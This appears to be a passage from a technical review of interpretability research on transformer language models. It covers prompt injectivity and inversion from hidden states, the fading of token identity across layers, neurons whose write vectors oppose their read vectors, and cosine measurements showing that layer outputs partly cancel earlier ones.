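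Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to trace how the word forms, comparing pairs of splits that end in the same piece. For example, "po" plus "or" gives a state close to the one for "poor", while "err" plus "or" gives a state unlike the one for "error". Copying the output of one early attention block from the successful run to the failed one moved the state 53 percent of the way towards "poor". For pairs that shared their first piece, copying the output of the next MLP block had the same effect. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP block combines it with the last piece.

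Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, from eight families, although some needed only 1 to 5 layers and others 5 to 10. This is the closest thing to a replication of the word-level account outside the Llama family. But they did not train probes for the original tokens, so the evidence for the collapse in probe accuracy still comes from two Llama models.

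Their failed splits could test whether forming a word makes its last token unreadable. When Llama-2-7b is given "advanced" as "advance" plus "d", it continues with "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. If word formation is the cause, probes should still find "d" in this case, but not "vanced" in the successful split "ad" plus "vanced".

### Why distinct prompts almost never collide

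Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, approached the question from the opposite direction. They asked whether two different prompts can ever produce exactly the same hidden state. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the final state at the last position when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the prompt $s$. Their theorem states that, after any finite number $T$ of training steps,

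$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s; \theta_T) \neq r(s'; \theta_T)$$

with probability one over the random initial weights. In other words, the map from prompts to last-token states is injective.

The theorem covers models that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must use gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series around each point. The common activation function GELU meets this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a corner at zero.

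To prove it, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. A gradient step is also a real-analytic map, and they show that it cannot map a region with volume into a set with no volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

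Collisions remain possible if someone builds them in. Two vocabulary items with exactly the same embedding, for example, would be indistinguishable in every prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states, and found no pair closer than $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end. Some of that increase may just reflect the residual stream vectors growing longer, which also increases the distances between them.

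They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, this meant comparing more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to 8 or even 4 bits also produced no collisions.

### Reconstructing a prompt from its hidden states

If hidden states identify the prompt, one could in principle recover it by running every possible prompt and comparing the results. Nikolaou and colleagues made this practical with an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer, and it works from left to right:

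1. Choose a candidate for the first token, run the model on it up to the chosen layer, and compare the result with the observed first state.
2. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token. Otherwise try another.
3. Add a candidate for the second token to the recovered first token, run the model again, and compare the result with the observed second state.
4. Continue until every position has a match.

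The state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once the earlier tokens have been recovered correctly, only the token at that position is unknown. Recovering a prompt of $T$ tokens therefore takes at most $T$ times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas the number of trials needed to test whole prompts grows exponentially with $T$. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

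On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT again recovered every token while trying less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary per token.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on the last layer of GPT-2. They gave the model an arbitrary vector in place of a real token's embedding and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's output matched the observed state. They then tested the real tokens whose embeddings were closest to that vector. This recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5 percent with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates.

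The failures were mostly common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The search probably caused these failures, rather than GPT-2 erasing function words more thoroughly than other words. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts that Słowikowski and Majewski used to compare the methods. When their own method chose a wrong token, the total mismatch with the observed states ended up about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery, so the last layer still contained enough information to distinguish the right token from the wrong one.

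### Present but not readable

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. That is right in the sense of their theorem, but it does not settle whether later layers erase features. A small example shows how a token can be fully recoverable and still defeat a linear probe. Suppose that a model reads token A or B in one of two contexts and ends up with these states:

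| Token | Context | State |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| A | 2 | (−1, −1) |
| B | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (1, −1) |

All four states are different, so the state determines the token. But no straight line separates the A states from the B states, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly. An algorithm that is given the context can identify the token. In context 1, for example, it only needs to check whether the state is (1, 1) or (−1, 1). SIPIT has the context available at every step because it has already recovered the prefix.

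SIPIT can also rerun the whole model from the first layer any number of times, while a later layer receives one state and can read it only with its own weights. So successful inversion does not show that the token is available to the rest of the network.

Even strong erasure is compatible with the theorem. Suppose an early component writes (3, 0) to signal a token and a later one cancels 99.9 percent of it, leaving (0.003, 0). The projection ratio falls to 0.001, and interference from other features could easily hide what is left. As long as the remainder isn't exactly zero, the state still differs from the one without the token. Even exact cancellation in one direction wouldn't necessarily make the two states identical, because other components may have read the token first and written something that depends on it.

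The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights, and it covers every token in the prompt, including those irrelevant to the prediction. It therefore can't show which features a model has learned to keep. Determining that requires knowing how much of a feature's signal remains and whether any later component reads it.

### The limits of finite precision

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. The closest pair of states after the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were separated by a Euclidean distance of 0.001. If that difference is spread evenly over the 4,096 entries, each entry differs by about 0.000016, so rounding could remove much of the difference.

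Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, found a case where rounding matters in practice. They proved that if two prompts differ only in that the second repeats the last token once more, their final states can become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. They also tested Gemma 7B on pairs of prompts that asked it to count a row of 1s, where the second row had one extra digit. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the smallest the number format could represent.

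This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, since arbitrarily close states can still be distinct in exact arithmetic. The collision tests don't rule it out either, because their prompts came from ordinary text and code, where long runs of one token are rare. When Barbero and colleagues had Gemma 7B copy a long row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Here the model loses the exact number of ones in the sequence, but it can still easily tell that the current token is a "1". The loss comes from attention averaging over many nearly identical positions, not from a component reading a feature and writing its negative. Erasure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for information to become unrecoverable.

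### States that resemble their last token

Other evidence suggests that the current token still influences the residual stream in deep layers. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared the state at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with the state at the same layer when the model reads only the prompt's last token after a start-of-text marker. The cosine similarity was high at every layer in all the models they studied. The state for the actual last token was often nearly the closest of all single-token states.

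This comparison uses states from the same layer, so it accounts for re-encoding. If a model always moves a token's information to a new direction at layer 8, the single-token state at layer 8 will have moved too. The logit lens would not detect such a change.

High similarity alone can be misleading because hidden states often share a large common component regardless of the text, so Dooms and Wilhelm used the first token of each prompt as a control. They also found that a lookup table with one vector per token helped SAEs reconstruct hidden states in deep layers, which is better evidence that the last token matters. Many latents in ordinary SAEs respond mainly to a single token, and the table was meant to make those latents unnecessary. In Pythia-1.4B, they measured how much the language model's loss increased, relative to the original loss, when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the true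 state.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | With a vector per token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The shrinking benefit is consistent with information about the current token gradually fading, but these SAEs were trained only briefly, so the exact trend may not be reliable.

This need not conflict with the collapse that Feucht and colleagues found, because the two studies looked at different kinds of positions. The sharp collapse occurs at the ends of multi-token words and names, while the similarity is an average over prompts that can end anywhere, including at one-token words. The probes also showed only a gradual decline on ordinary text.

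The similarity also doesn't show that the token's original vector has survived. A model will predict "Obama" whether its input is "Barack" alone or a longer text ending in "Barack". The late states for the two inputs could be similar because they contain the same prediction, even if some component had completely cancelled the embedding of "Barack".

### Whether later layers still use the token

Exact copying can test whether a model uses token identity, because a model can't repeat a text word for word from its meaning alone. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found that four models have separate sets of attention heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words or concepts. The concept heads are mostly in early-to-middle layers and attend to the last token of a word, where the representation of the whole word forms. The token heads are more scattered and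 more likely to appear in late layers.

In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens but left its ability to translate words intact. Ablating the concept heads damaged translation but not exact copying. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the top 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead, for example turning "in many cases" into "many times".

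An attention head in a late layer reads only the residual streams at that layer. If it copies a token, the token's identity must still be present at the position the head attends to, in a form the head's linear map can extract. So at least some token identities survive into late layers and affect the output. But the evidence is clearest for random tokens, which don't combine into words. For an ordinary word, the model can use either set of heads, so correct copying doesn't show that the last piece of the word is still readable.

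The same group then used the heads' weights to look for both kinds of information in a single hidden state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the $W_{OV}$ matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b, and did the same for the token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by one of these sums keeps the information that those heads would normally copy.

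Feucht and colleagues tested the result with word arithmetic. With the concept matrix, the state for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was usually closest to "Beijing". Accuracy on such tasks reached 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for the raw states. The token matrix worked better for changes in spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing". Both kinds of arithmetic still worked when they reduced each matrix to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions.

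Each state came from the last token of a word, the position where the 2024 probes lost the tokens of multi-token words. Information about a word's written form can therefore remain at that position, in a part of the stream that some heads read. But these tests were much easier than the probes' because they required only the nearest match among the words in one task, not the right token out of 32,000. Knowing that a word ends in "-ing" also doesn't identify its last token.

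If a token becomes unreadable at its own position, the model may still have a copy elsewhere. Attention heads in early layers often copy each token to the next position, and heads in later layers use these copies to find where a repeated sequence continues. A later position can also read the original token in its own early layers, before any component has removed it. Its deep layers cannot do so directly, because attention at layer 20, for example, reads other positions only as they are at layer 20.

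An erased token can still influence the output through a copy that an earlier layer made at another position. Even if SIPIT recovers a token perfectly, the token may have no further influence. To test whether a model still uses a token at its own position, a researcher has to remove the token's remaining trace there, leave the copies alone, and check whether the predictions change.

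## Neurons whose weights write against what they detect

Probes and inversion can show that a token has become hard to read, but not which component made it so. The weights of MLP neurons offer a more direct way to look for that component. A neuron's read and write vectors are fixed after training, so a researcher can search a whole model, without running any text through it, for neurons that subtract what they detect. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues took such neurons as a hint of deletion. Later studies found many more, at depths that vary between models, but it is unclear how many of them erase anything.

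### What the cosine measures

For a neuron with read vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and write vector $w_{\text{out}}$, the test is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}}) = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}.$$

When a neuron fires with activation $a$, the residual stream's component along the neuron's read direction $w_{\text{in}}$ changes by $a \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})$. If the cosine is negative, firing reduces the component the neuron detected. If the cosine is −1, this reduction is the neuron's only direct effect on the residual stream.

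The cosine between a real neuron's input and output weights rarely comes close to −1. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) reports that it stays between about −0.8 and 0.8 in two GPT-2 models and a small Pythia model. A neuron at −0.8 that removes 0.8 units of what it detected also writes 0.6 units in a perpendicular direction. At −0.5, it removes 0.5 units and writes 0.87 units in a perpendicular direction. Strongly opposed neurons therefore also add something new, and some may be re-encoding a feature rather than just deleting it.

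Even a cosine of −0.5 is far from what chance would produce. In the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has an absolute value of about 0.02.

The cosine doesn't measure how often or how strongly a neuron fires, or how long its write vector is. At the same activation, a neuron with a cosine of −0.4 removes as much as one with −0.8 if its write vector is twice as long. A write vector can also have several effects. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits write vectors into "channels", each tied to its own group of tokens, which all act at once when the neuron fires. A neuron could cancel its input through one channel and promote new tokens through the others, and its overall cosine would be only mildly negative.

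### Token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues began by looking for neurons that fire on particular tokens regardless of context, using over 5 million tokens of text. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Neurons in these models use ReLU, so their activations are either positive or exactly zero.

They looked for token detectors, neurons that fire nearly every time one of a few tokens appears and rarely on anything else. They began with neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of activations. Among those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95 percent of the time they appeared. If the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95 percent of the neuron's activations, they classified the neuron as a token detector.

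Voita and colleagues searched the first half of OPT-66B and found 5,351 token detectors, fewer than one in 200 of the neurons there. Most respond to variants of a single word. Each layer's detectors mostly cover tokens that detectors in earlier layers do not, and all the detectors together cover more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Most tokens therefore have no detector, so detectors alone cannot explain why token identity fades in general.

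To find out what the detectors do, Voita and colleagues multiplied each one's write vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. They looked at both the highest-scoring tokens, which the neuron promotes, and the lowest-scoring tokens, which it suppresses. Earlier research had mostly looked at the highest. Neuron 34220 in layer 5 fires on "weather" and its variants. It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and "weather" itself is among the tokens it suppresses most. More than 80 percent of the detectors have a write vector that points away from their trigger tokens.

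Voita and colleagues concluded that the model explicitly removes the current token, rather than gradually obscuring it with updates that help predict the next one. Such updates alone would not explain why a detector specifically suppresses the tokens that trigger it.

A random write vector would point away from a given token about half the time, so 80 percent looks like a real effect. But a fair comparison would count how often the same detectors point away from tokens that don't trigger them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that thousands of components push down every token in every context, including tokens that were never plausible predictions. Such general suppression cannot easily explain cases like "weather", where the trigger ranks near the bottom of the vocabulary, but Voita and colleagues note that not all triggers rank so low.

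A harder problem is that OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a vector that lowers the logit of "weather" also points against the embedding of "weather". The detector could be deleting the old token from the residual stream, or it could be stopping the model from predicting "weather weather", the output motive described earlier. A detector in layer 10 fires on forms of "he" and "him" but most strongly suppresses forms of "his", which don't trigger it. This fits the output motive, since "his" rarely follows "he" or "him", but it would also fit deletion of a direction that all these pronouns share.

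The scores are also less reliable this early in the model. The two lowest-scoring tokens for the "weather" neuron are the unrelated fragments "bart" and "antry". Almost 60 more layers process the stream after layer 5, and they can change how the neuron's output affects the logits. Earlier layers may also have moved the token's identity to another direction, in which case a vector that points against the embedding would not cancel it.

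OPT's token detectors would suit an ablation test because their triggers are known. If they erase the tokens they detect, switching off all the detectors for "weather" should keep the projection ratio of that token's embedding higher in later layers. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether neurons were on or off, so their results don't show how much of the embedding the detectors remove.

### Suppression near the output

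Many neurons in the last layers also lower the scores of particular tokens, but these are usually tokens that might come next. Gurnee and colleagues studied five versions of GPT2-medium trained from different random starting weights. They multiplied the neurons' write vectors by the unembedding matrix and looked for neurons that barely affect most tokens but strongly lower the scores of a few related ones, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. They called these suppression neurons. Prediction neurons instead raise the scores of a few related tokens. They become common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

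Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and help the model estimate its probability. If so, they are adjusting a prediction the model is still forming rather than erasing an old feature.

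*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* proposes that transformers work in four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building features, forming predictions, and "residual sharpening", in which the final layers eliminate obsolete features that add noise to the prediction. The evidence for this last stage is the late concentration of suppression neurons noted earlier and the finding that the final MLP blocks write the longest vectors. The paper leaves open whether these neurons delete features, rule out invalid tokens or calibrate the model's confidence.

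Two of the paper's other results favour calibration. In some Pythia models, the predictions decoded from the stream become less certain in the last layers, whereas sharpening would make them more certain. The other result comes from probes trained to predict from a single neuron's activation whether the next token would be "ing". Probes on the best suppression neurons were about as accurate as the model itself, so these neurons carry information about the upcoming token.

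The method would also miss many neurons that free space in the residual stream. It finds suppression neurons by their effect on the logits, but a neuron could delete a feature that has no direct effect on any logit.

Late layers can suppress information the model still needs, including the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models counting characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads suppressed the correct count by about 9 percent of the probability mass, and its MLP block suppressed it by another 8 percent.

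### Neurons with gates

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors instead of one. A gated neuron adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream. Swish resembles ReLU but is slightly negative for negative inputs. When $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is clearly positive, the gate is open, and the sign of $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ decides whether the neuron adds $w_{\text{out}}$ or subtracts it.

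If $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ point in opposite directions and the gate is open, the neuron pushes the residual stream's component along $w_{\text{in}}$ towards zero, whether that component is positive or negative. The sign of the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is uninformative by itself, because reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips this sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

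Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used these cosines to sort neurons into six classes. They treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Gate and write vectors clearly aligned or opposed | Gate and write vectors roughly perpendicular |
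|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. In the conditional forms, the gate typically detects something else. For example, if $w_{\text{in}}$ detects a prediction of the word "review" and the gate detects contexts where a verb should come next, a conditional depletion neuron weakens that prediction only in those contexts.

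Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in somewhat earlier layers.

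In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class, and more than 80 percent of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons, so the two kinds of depletion neurons together make up less than 5 percent of the model's neurons. Other neurons may still slightly weaken what they read, because the 0.5 threshold excludes mildly negative cosines.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening, but one of their examples shows that a neuron's class alone does not determine what it does. Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron for the word "again". It often fires strongly on punctuation when the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and lowers the score of "again", a similar word that would be wrong there. But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the neuron's gate is slightly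 negative, which reverses its output and raises the score of "again".

The reversal can also go the other way. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports that when its gate is closed, a neuron whose weights look like enrichment writes against what it read. In gated models, determining a neuron's effect therefore requires both the sign of the cosine and the state of the gate.

### Early in some models, late in others

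The studies differ on where in the model neurons oppose their inputs. OPT's token detectors are in the first half of the model. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all neurons that fire on a very large share of tokens have almost opposite read and write vectors, and that most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the layers. In gated models, depletion neurons appear in late layers, and Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these models are organized quite differently. They add that the OPT detectors may not be depletion neurons, because Voita and colleagues compared write vectors with tokens, not with the neurons' own read vectors.

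The frequently active GPT-2 neurons seem poorly suited to selective deletion. A neuron that is almost always on responds almost linearly, so it subtracts a roughly constant fraction of the component along its read vector, plus a fixed offset. It would dampen that direction on nearly every token, not just when a particular feature is present or no longer useful. Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern among their unexplained results.

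Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found that most neurons in ungated models write against what they detect. They trained models with 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters, and compared each neuron's write vector with the direction it responds to on real text, taking normalization into account. In the 405-million-parameter models, 83 percent of neurons wrote at more than 90 degrees to that direction, compared with half before training. The 90-degree threshold is much looser than a cosine of −0.5, which corresponds to 120 degrees. But among the 16 strongest pairs of read and write vectors in each block, 98.5 percent were opposed.

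Oh and colleagues found, from the weights alone, that opposition grew stronger from the first block to just before the middle, and that neurons that reinforce their input became common only in the second half. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in gated models, so the type of neuron probably explains at least part of the disagreement.

Training produces the opposition between these neurons' read and write vectors. It appeared within the first few percent of training on ordinary text, but did not form when Oh and colleagues trained on shuffled tokens. They also swapped write vectors between neurons partway through training. As training resumed, each neuron's write vector moved back towards the one it had before the swap, while the read vectors barely changed. When they did this earlier in training, the loss recovered fully but the write vectors recovered only partly, so the model needs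 a suitable pairing but not exactly the original one.

If five in six neurons oppose their input, most are unlikely to specialize in clearing unused features. About seven in ten neurons had an output that opposed what they detected, had little effect on the logits, and reached the read vectors of later blocks. The part of an opposed write that is perpendicular to the detected direction may therefore matter as much as the part that cancels. Oh and colleagues found that a neuron's contribution kept about three fifths of the strength expected if the stream carried it forward unchanged after four blocks, and about a fifth after twelve. The decline was similar for every kind of neuron they distinguished, whereas selective clearing should remove some contributions much faster than others.

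Only about one in twelve neurons changed the logits substantially, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the model. The tokens a neuron promotes and suppresses are therefore a poor guide to what most early neurons do, which further weakens the case for interpreting OPT's early detectors by their token scores.

### Interventions on opposed neurons

Gerstner and Schütze left ablations of depletion neurons to future work. *Weakening Neurons* (2026), a follow-up that Oh and colleagues cite, attributes "outsize influence" to neurons of this kind. But these neurons could affect the output strongly through calibration or the new content they write, so a large effect alone would not show that they free space in the residual stream.

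Oh and colleagues reversed the write vectors of opposed neurons, which shifted the model's output towards common tokens. Reversal is a harsher test than ablation because a neuron that normally subtracts one unit now adds one, a change of two units, and the perpendicular part of its output also changes sign. The shift might mean that opposed neurons normally suppress common tokens, or that the model predicts them more when disrupted. Oh and colleagues leave open why training favours opposed pairs.

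Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested individual neurons more gently, using activation patching. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Using only the weights, they selected neurons and other write directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie". They then replaced each one's activation on a true statement with its activation on a matching false statement, and vice versa, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed.

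In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect. Many others had equally clear labels, but some had no effect and some worked against the correct answer. A label read from the weights shows which tokens a neuron could affect, but not whether the neuron matters on a given task or which answer it supports.

Ahmad and colleagues also varied the strength of the main neurons' signal. Of the 81 selected directions that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in proportion to its strength. This resembles erasure, because these later components respond to a written signal by opposing its effect. The opposition varied widely in size. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron lowered the margin between the two answers by 5.7, compared with a total of 18.76 for the whole model. In Llama-3-8B, another lowered it by only 0.10, compared with a total of 7.78.

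These neurons reduce a signal that the model is about to use for its answer, rather than one it no longer needs. Their opposition could keep the model from becoming overconfident. The more closely a direction's read vector matched the main neuron's write vector, the more strongly that direction tended to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. But this match does not predict whether the response opposes or reinforces the signal.

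## How much each layer's output cancels what is already there

Neuron weights alone don't show how much a model cancels on real text, so several studies have measured the outputs of whole layers, including attention. In many current models, these outputs partly oppose what earlier layers wrote, mostly in the first half or two thirds of the network. But the most detailed analysis suggests that layers oppose almost any vector this way, so the opposition is weak evidence that they delete particular features.

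### Two cosines

Let $c_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$ be everything layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. The block-to-stream cosine compares this output with the stream that entered the layer:

$$\cos(c_\ell, h_{\ell-1}) = \frac{c_\ell \cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert}.$$

Researchers usually interpret a negative value as erasing what is already there, a value near zero as writing something new, and a positive value as strengthening what is there. They can also calculate the value separately for attention and MLP blocks.

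The layer-to-layer cosine, $\cos(c_\ell, c_{\ell+1})$, compares the outputs of two consecutive layers. Suppose both outputs have length 1 and their cosine is −0.2. If the first is (1, 0), the second is about (−0.2, 0.98), and their sum is (0.8, 0.98). The second layer has removed a fifth of the first output, so the projection ratio falls from 1 to 0.8. Most of the second output is orthogonal to the first. The amount removed also depends on the second output's length, so at the same cosine, an output twice as long would remove two fifths.

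Neither cosine identifies which features a layer has changed. If the stream is (10, 2) and a layer adds (1, −1), the block-to-stream cosine is about 0.55, although the layer has removed half of the second feature. If the layer instead adds (−0.5, −0.1), the cosine is −1, but every feature has shrunk by the same 5 percent and the next component receives the same normalized input as before. The stream can also get longer when the cosine is negative. For example, an output half as long as the stream, with a cosine of −0.2, lengthens it by about 2 percent.

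### A first half that cancels and a second half that adds

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream for the 80-layer model Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. The first layer's output is nearly perpendicular to the stream. The next few layers mostly strengthen what is there, and the rest of the first half mostly weakens it. Around the middle of the network, the cosine abruptly turns positive, and later layers strengthen the stream. Other Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen 3 models show a similar pattern.

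At about the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B, layer outputs also become much shorter relative to the stream, except in the last few layers, and the predictions that the logit lens reads from the stream start to approach the model's final output. The positive cosines in the second half probably come from layers adding to a prediction that the stream already contains.

In the same study, replacing the stream at one token's position with an average over many examples changed the answers to arithmetic questions only in about the first half of the network. Layers therefore write against the stream mostly while the model still depends on much of its contents, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the first half clears features the model has finished using. Some individual features could still be obsolete in the first half, since this test replaces everything at a position at once.

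In the same study, skipping one late layer barely changes what the other late layers write, so they seem to work independently on information already in the stream. The stream must hold all of that information at once, so its width could be a bottleneck. But these late layers mostly strengthen the stream, so any such bottleneck does not make them cancel more overall.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that the cosine between a layer's output and the stream is markedly lower in Pythia models when a reasoning problem requires more steps, and interprets this as more novel computation. This interpretation makes sense when a positive cosine falls towards zero, but once the cosine is negative, a further fall means more cancellation.

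### Why the weights suggest the opposite order

These measurements seem to contradict the weight studies, which found depletion neurons mostly near the end of gated models. Gerstner and Schütze found that in layers 7 to 11 of Llama-3.2-3B, up to half of all neurons write along or against a direction they read, and most of these have weights that would strengthen that direction.

For the early layers, much of the disagreement comes from the gates. Swish returns about 0.73 for a gate input of 1 and about −0.27 for a gate input of −1. If a neuron's read and write vectors point the same way, then for each unit it reads, it adds about 0.73 units when the gate input is 1 and subtracts about 0.27 units when it is −1. An open gate therefore has a larger effect than a closed one, but closed gates are more common. In ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62 and 83 percent of gates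 were closed at a token. If three quarters of such neurons had a gate input of −1 and the rest had a gate input of 1, the subtractions would slightly exceed the additions.

Oh and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the first blocks of the gated model OLMo-1B. The weights suggest that neurons there strengthen their input, but on real text the neurons oppose it. In the ungated models Oh and colleagues trained, the weights alone gave the right sign of the effect for 96 to 99 percent of neurons.

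Closed gates don't explain all of the opposition. In the middle layers of OLMo-1B, 97 percent of neurons opposed their input on real text. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the output of closed gates to zero, 63 percent still did.

The two methods may disagree in the last layers because the weight studies count neurons, whereas the cosine sums everything a layer writes, including attention output. The longest writes therefore affect the cosine most. A few depletion neurons can weaken particular words while the layer as a whole strengthens the prediction, just as the cosine in the earlier example was 0.55 even though half a feature was lost. This explanation is less certain than the one for early layers, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan's main measurements stop five eighths of the way through each model.

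### Each layer partly reverses the one before

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) calculated the cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

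Patrawala and colleagues compared these values with two baselines to see whether chance could produce them. The cosine between two random vectors in the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Real outputs are less varied than random vectors, because 500 to 800 directions account for 80 percent of the variation in a layer's output. The second baseline accounts for this by comparing one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is still about three standard deviations from that average.

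Both baselines make chance overlap an unlikely explanation. But they assume the two layers are independent, when the second layer receives the first layer's output. They therefore cannot show what the second layer is responding to.

Patrawala and colleagues also note that earlier research found positive cosines between layer outputs in vision transformers, which apply a similar architecture to images. Adding outputs to a shared stream therefore does not automatically make layers oppose each other. This comparison can't identify the cause of the difference, because the data and the training task both differ. Training clearly matters, because OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5 percent of its training, but adjacent layers in the middle of the network had begun to oppose each other by 21 percent.

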